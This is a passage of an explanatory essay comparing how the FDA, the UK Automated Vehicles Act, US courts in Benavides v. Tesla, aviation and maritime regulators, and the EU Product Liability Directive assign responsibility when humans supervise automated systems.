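Software classed as a medical device is allowed but regulated, so someone examines the product beforehand if the clinician can't examine its reasoning in time. Depending on the risk, the maker may have to show the FDA that the software is safe and effective, or that it is similar enough to a product already on the market. The FDA has cleared the TREWS sepsis system, for example.

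The exemption is also weak because a maker can meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's purpose, data, testing and limitations in plain language, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations don't reliably help people catch errors. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their design allows independent review. A test that included busy clinicians and some deliberately wrong advice would be more convincing than a well-written label.

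### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A person in the driving seat who has to keep watching the road is still the driver.

The government will authorise cars that pass this test, and a company must take responsibility for how each one drives. When the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". She generally can't be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. She must still be fit to drive, have insurance and make sure child passengers wear seat belts.

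The car can signal her to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. She must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. Meanwhile the car must keep driving safely, and it must be able to deal with the situation if she doesn't respond. She loses her immunity at the end of the transition period even if she ignores the demand. The arrangement resembles the one in UN Regulation 157, but the Act also settles who is responsible during the transition period.

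Some cars will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator will have to detect and deal with problems during the journey, perhaps from a remote centre.

The Act also makes it an offence for companies to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself when it is not authorised to. If a company hides safety information or gives false information, it and its senior managers can face prosecution, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured.

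Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims therefore don't have to wait for a court to decide whether the software or its maker was at fault.

The main difficulty is the sharp line between driving and not driving. A driver using a very good supervised system may have as little to do as a user-in-charge, but she keeps all of the driver's legal duties. The sharp line does at least make clear which role she has. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

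### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how American courts can divide fault when a driver was supposed to supervise. In April 2019 George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, which required him to watch the road, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

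McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Tesla argued that he alone was responsible and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs accepted that he was partly to blame, but argued that Tesla had allowed people to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, had done too little to keep drivers attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

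In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million and Tesla's share at about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant at the trial.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla could still appeal to a higher court, so the award may change. The company has also argued that a pretrial agreement limits the total to about $172 million.

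McGee could have prevented the crash by leaving the phone on the floor or braking before he reached for it. The jury gave him most of the blame but also held Tesla responsible for its part in making his inattention dangerous. In the Tempe criminal case, by contrast, only the operator was convicted.

One jury's verdict doesn't create a general rule that makers of supervised systems must pay a third. Another jury might weigh the same facts differently, especially McGee's foot on the accelerator. But the size of the award gives companies a strong reason not to rely on a warning in the manual. Under the British Act, McGee would also have been the driver, because his car needed him to watch the road, so the immunity would not have protected him.

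### Pilots and ships' masters

International aviation standards give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft, but they also specify how to use that authority in some emergencies, such as when the pilot receives a collision-avoidance order.

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), divides AI systems by how much authority the person keeps.

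| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies information or supports a decision | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Shares decisions and actions with the person | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, within safeguards | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI, *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07*. It covers levels 1 and 2, leaving level 3 for later, and sets out how applicants could show that a system is reliable and that people can work with it. The agency plans to follow it with proposals for particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic management. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act support this work by requiring aviation rules on AI safety components to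 take account of the Act's high-risk requirements.

Level 2B is the most interesting for live decisions because authority can pass between the person and the machine, as Inagaki recommended. It also needs the most care, because when a pilot and an AI system can both act, each has to track what the other is doing at every moment. In the Nagoya crash, the pilots and the autopilot worked against each other.

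EASA has been cautious about reducing the number of pilots at the controls. After studying airliners flown by one pilot during the cruise, it concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, this could not be adequately shown to be as safe as flying with two. A second pilot can notice when the first falls ill or makes a mistake, and so far no system has been shown to do this well enough.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. Its working groups agreed that such a ship must always have a human master, however autonomous it is. The master does not have to be on board, but must have the means to intervene when necessary.

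The International Maritime Organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026, learn from its use, and adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032. This order is sensible because few autonomous ships have operated for long.

Keeping a master gives coastguards and courts somebody to deal with, but it doesn't ensure that a master on shore can do much. A large ship may take several minutes to stop, so the master often has more time to act than an aircraft pilot, but she depends on cameras and a data link. If the link fails just as two ships meet, she is still responsible for her ship but can't control it. Designers therefore have to give the ship a safe way to continue or stop on its own. Otherwise the master could become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

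### Claims against the maker

Safety rules don't by themselves compensate a person who gets hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm caused by products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Products put on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes in a device or over the internet. A court can also consider a system's ability to learn after its sale, and a maker may be liable if it introduces a defect in an update or fails to fix a defect with an update.

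If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, its failure to do so can count as evidence of a defect. This could help a patient whose sepsis the software missed. But not every missed case proves a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect software to be right every time.

AI systems are hard for outsiders to investigate, so the directive gives claimants some help. If a patient makes a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a maker that ignored it might therefore have to prove that its system was safe.

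A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technical evidence makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the claim is probably right. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict this.

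Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the maker still owes the victim full compensation. For example, a company whose software gives a dangerous recommendation can't reduce the patient's claim by arguing that the doctor should have rejected it, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital afterwards. The 1985 directive had the same rule, but it matters more now that the law clearly covers software.

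In the Florida case, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the $129 million in compensation. Under the EU rule, if a court found the car defective, the maker would owe a bystander full compensation, however careless the driver was. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the American award.

A court can reduce or refuse compensation to a person who was supposed to supervise, such as a driver, if her own fault contributed to her injury. But makers have to allow for foreseeable behaviour, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A maker that knows drivers look away will struggle to argue that a design is safe if it depends on their never doing so.

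The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. It doesn't let a football club claim prize money lost through an offside system's mistake.

### When the person had no chance to intervene

These regimes differ on who is responsible when a system makes a dangerous mistake and alerts the person overseeing it only half a second before someone is hurt.

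| Rules | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider and the deployer, who may face fines for inadequate oversight |
| FDA device rules | The maker, which may have to satisfy the agency before selling the software |
| Automated Vehicles Act, with self-driving on | The authorised company for the way the car drives, and the insurer for the victim's compensation |
| Supervised driving | The driver first, though a court may also hold the maker liable |
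| Aviation and shipping | The pilot or master keeps formal authority, while the operator and maker have safety duties |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The maker, if the product was defective |

The British Act protects the person most clearly because it exempts her in advance from watching the road, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether half a second was enough time to react. The FDA's approach also deals with the problem early, but it doesn't give the clinician immunity, so a patient could still sue her for negligence.

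Supervised driving is the hardest case. As with the operator in Tempe, courts can reasonably expect the driver to have been watching before the alert. If the car suddenly swerved while she was paying full attention, she would have a good defence. McGee's case suggests that if she had been looking at her phone for ten seconds, she would probably share the blame with a manufacturer that had made it easy to look away.

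The AI Act's burden on companies can also be lighter than it looks. Most of its duties haven't started, and although a regulator can fine a hospital for giving a nurse no real authority, the fine doesn't go to the patient. To get compensation, the patient would need a claim against the maker under product liability law or against the hospital under national negligence law. Formal authority doesn't prove that a pilot or ship's master was at fault, but it makes her an obvious person for investigators to question first, even when the system's designers made the decisions that mattered.
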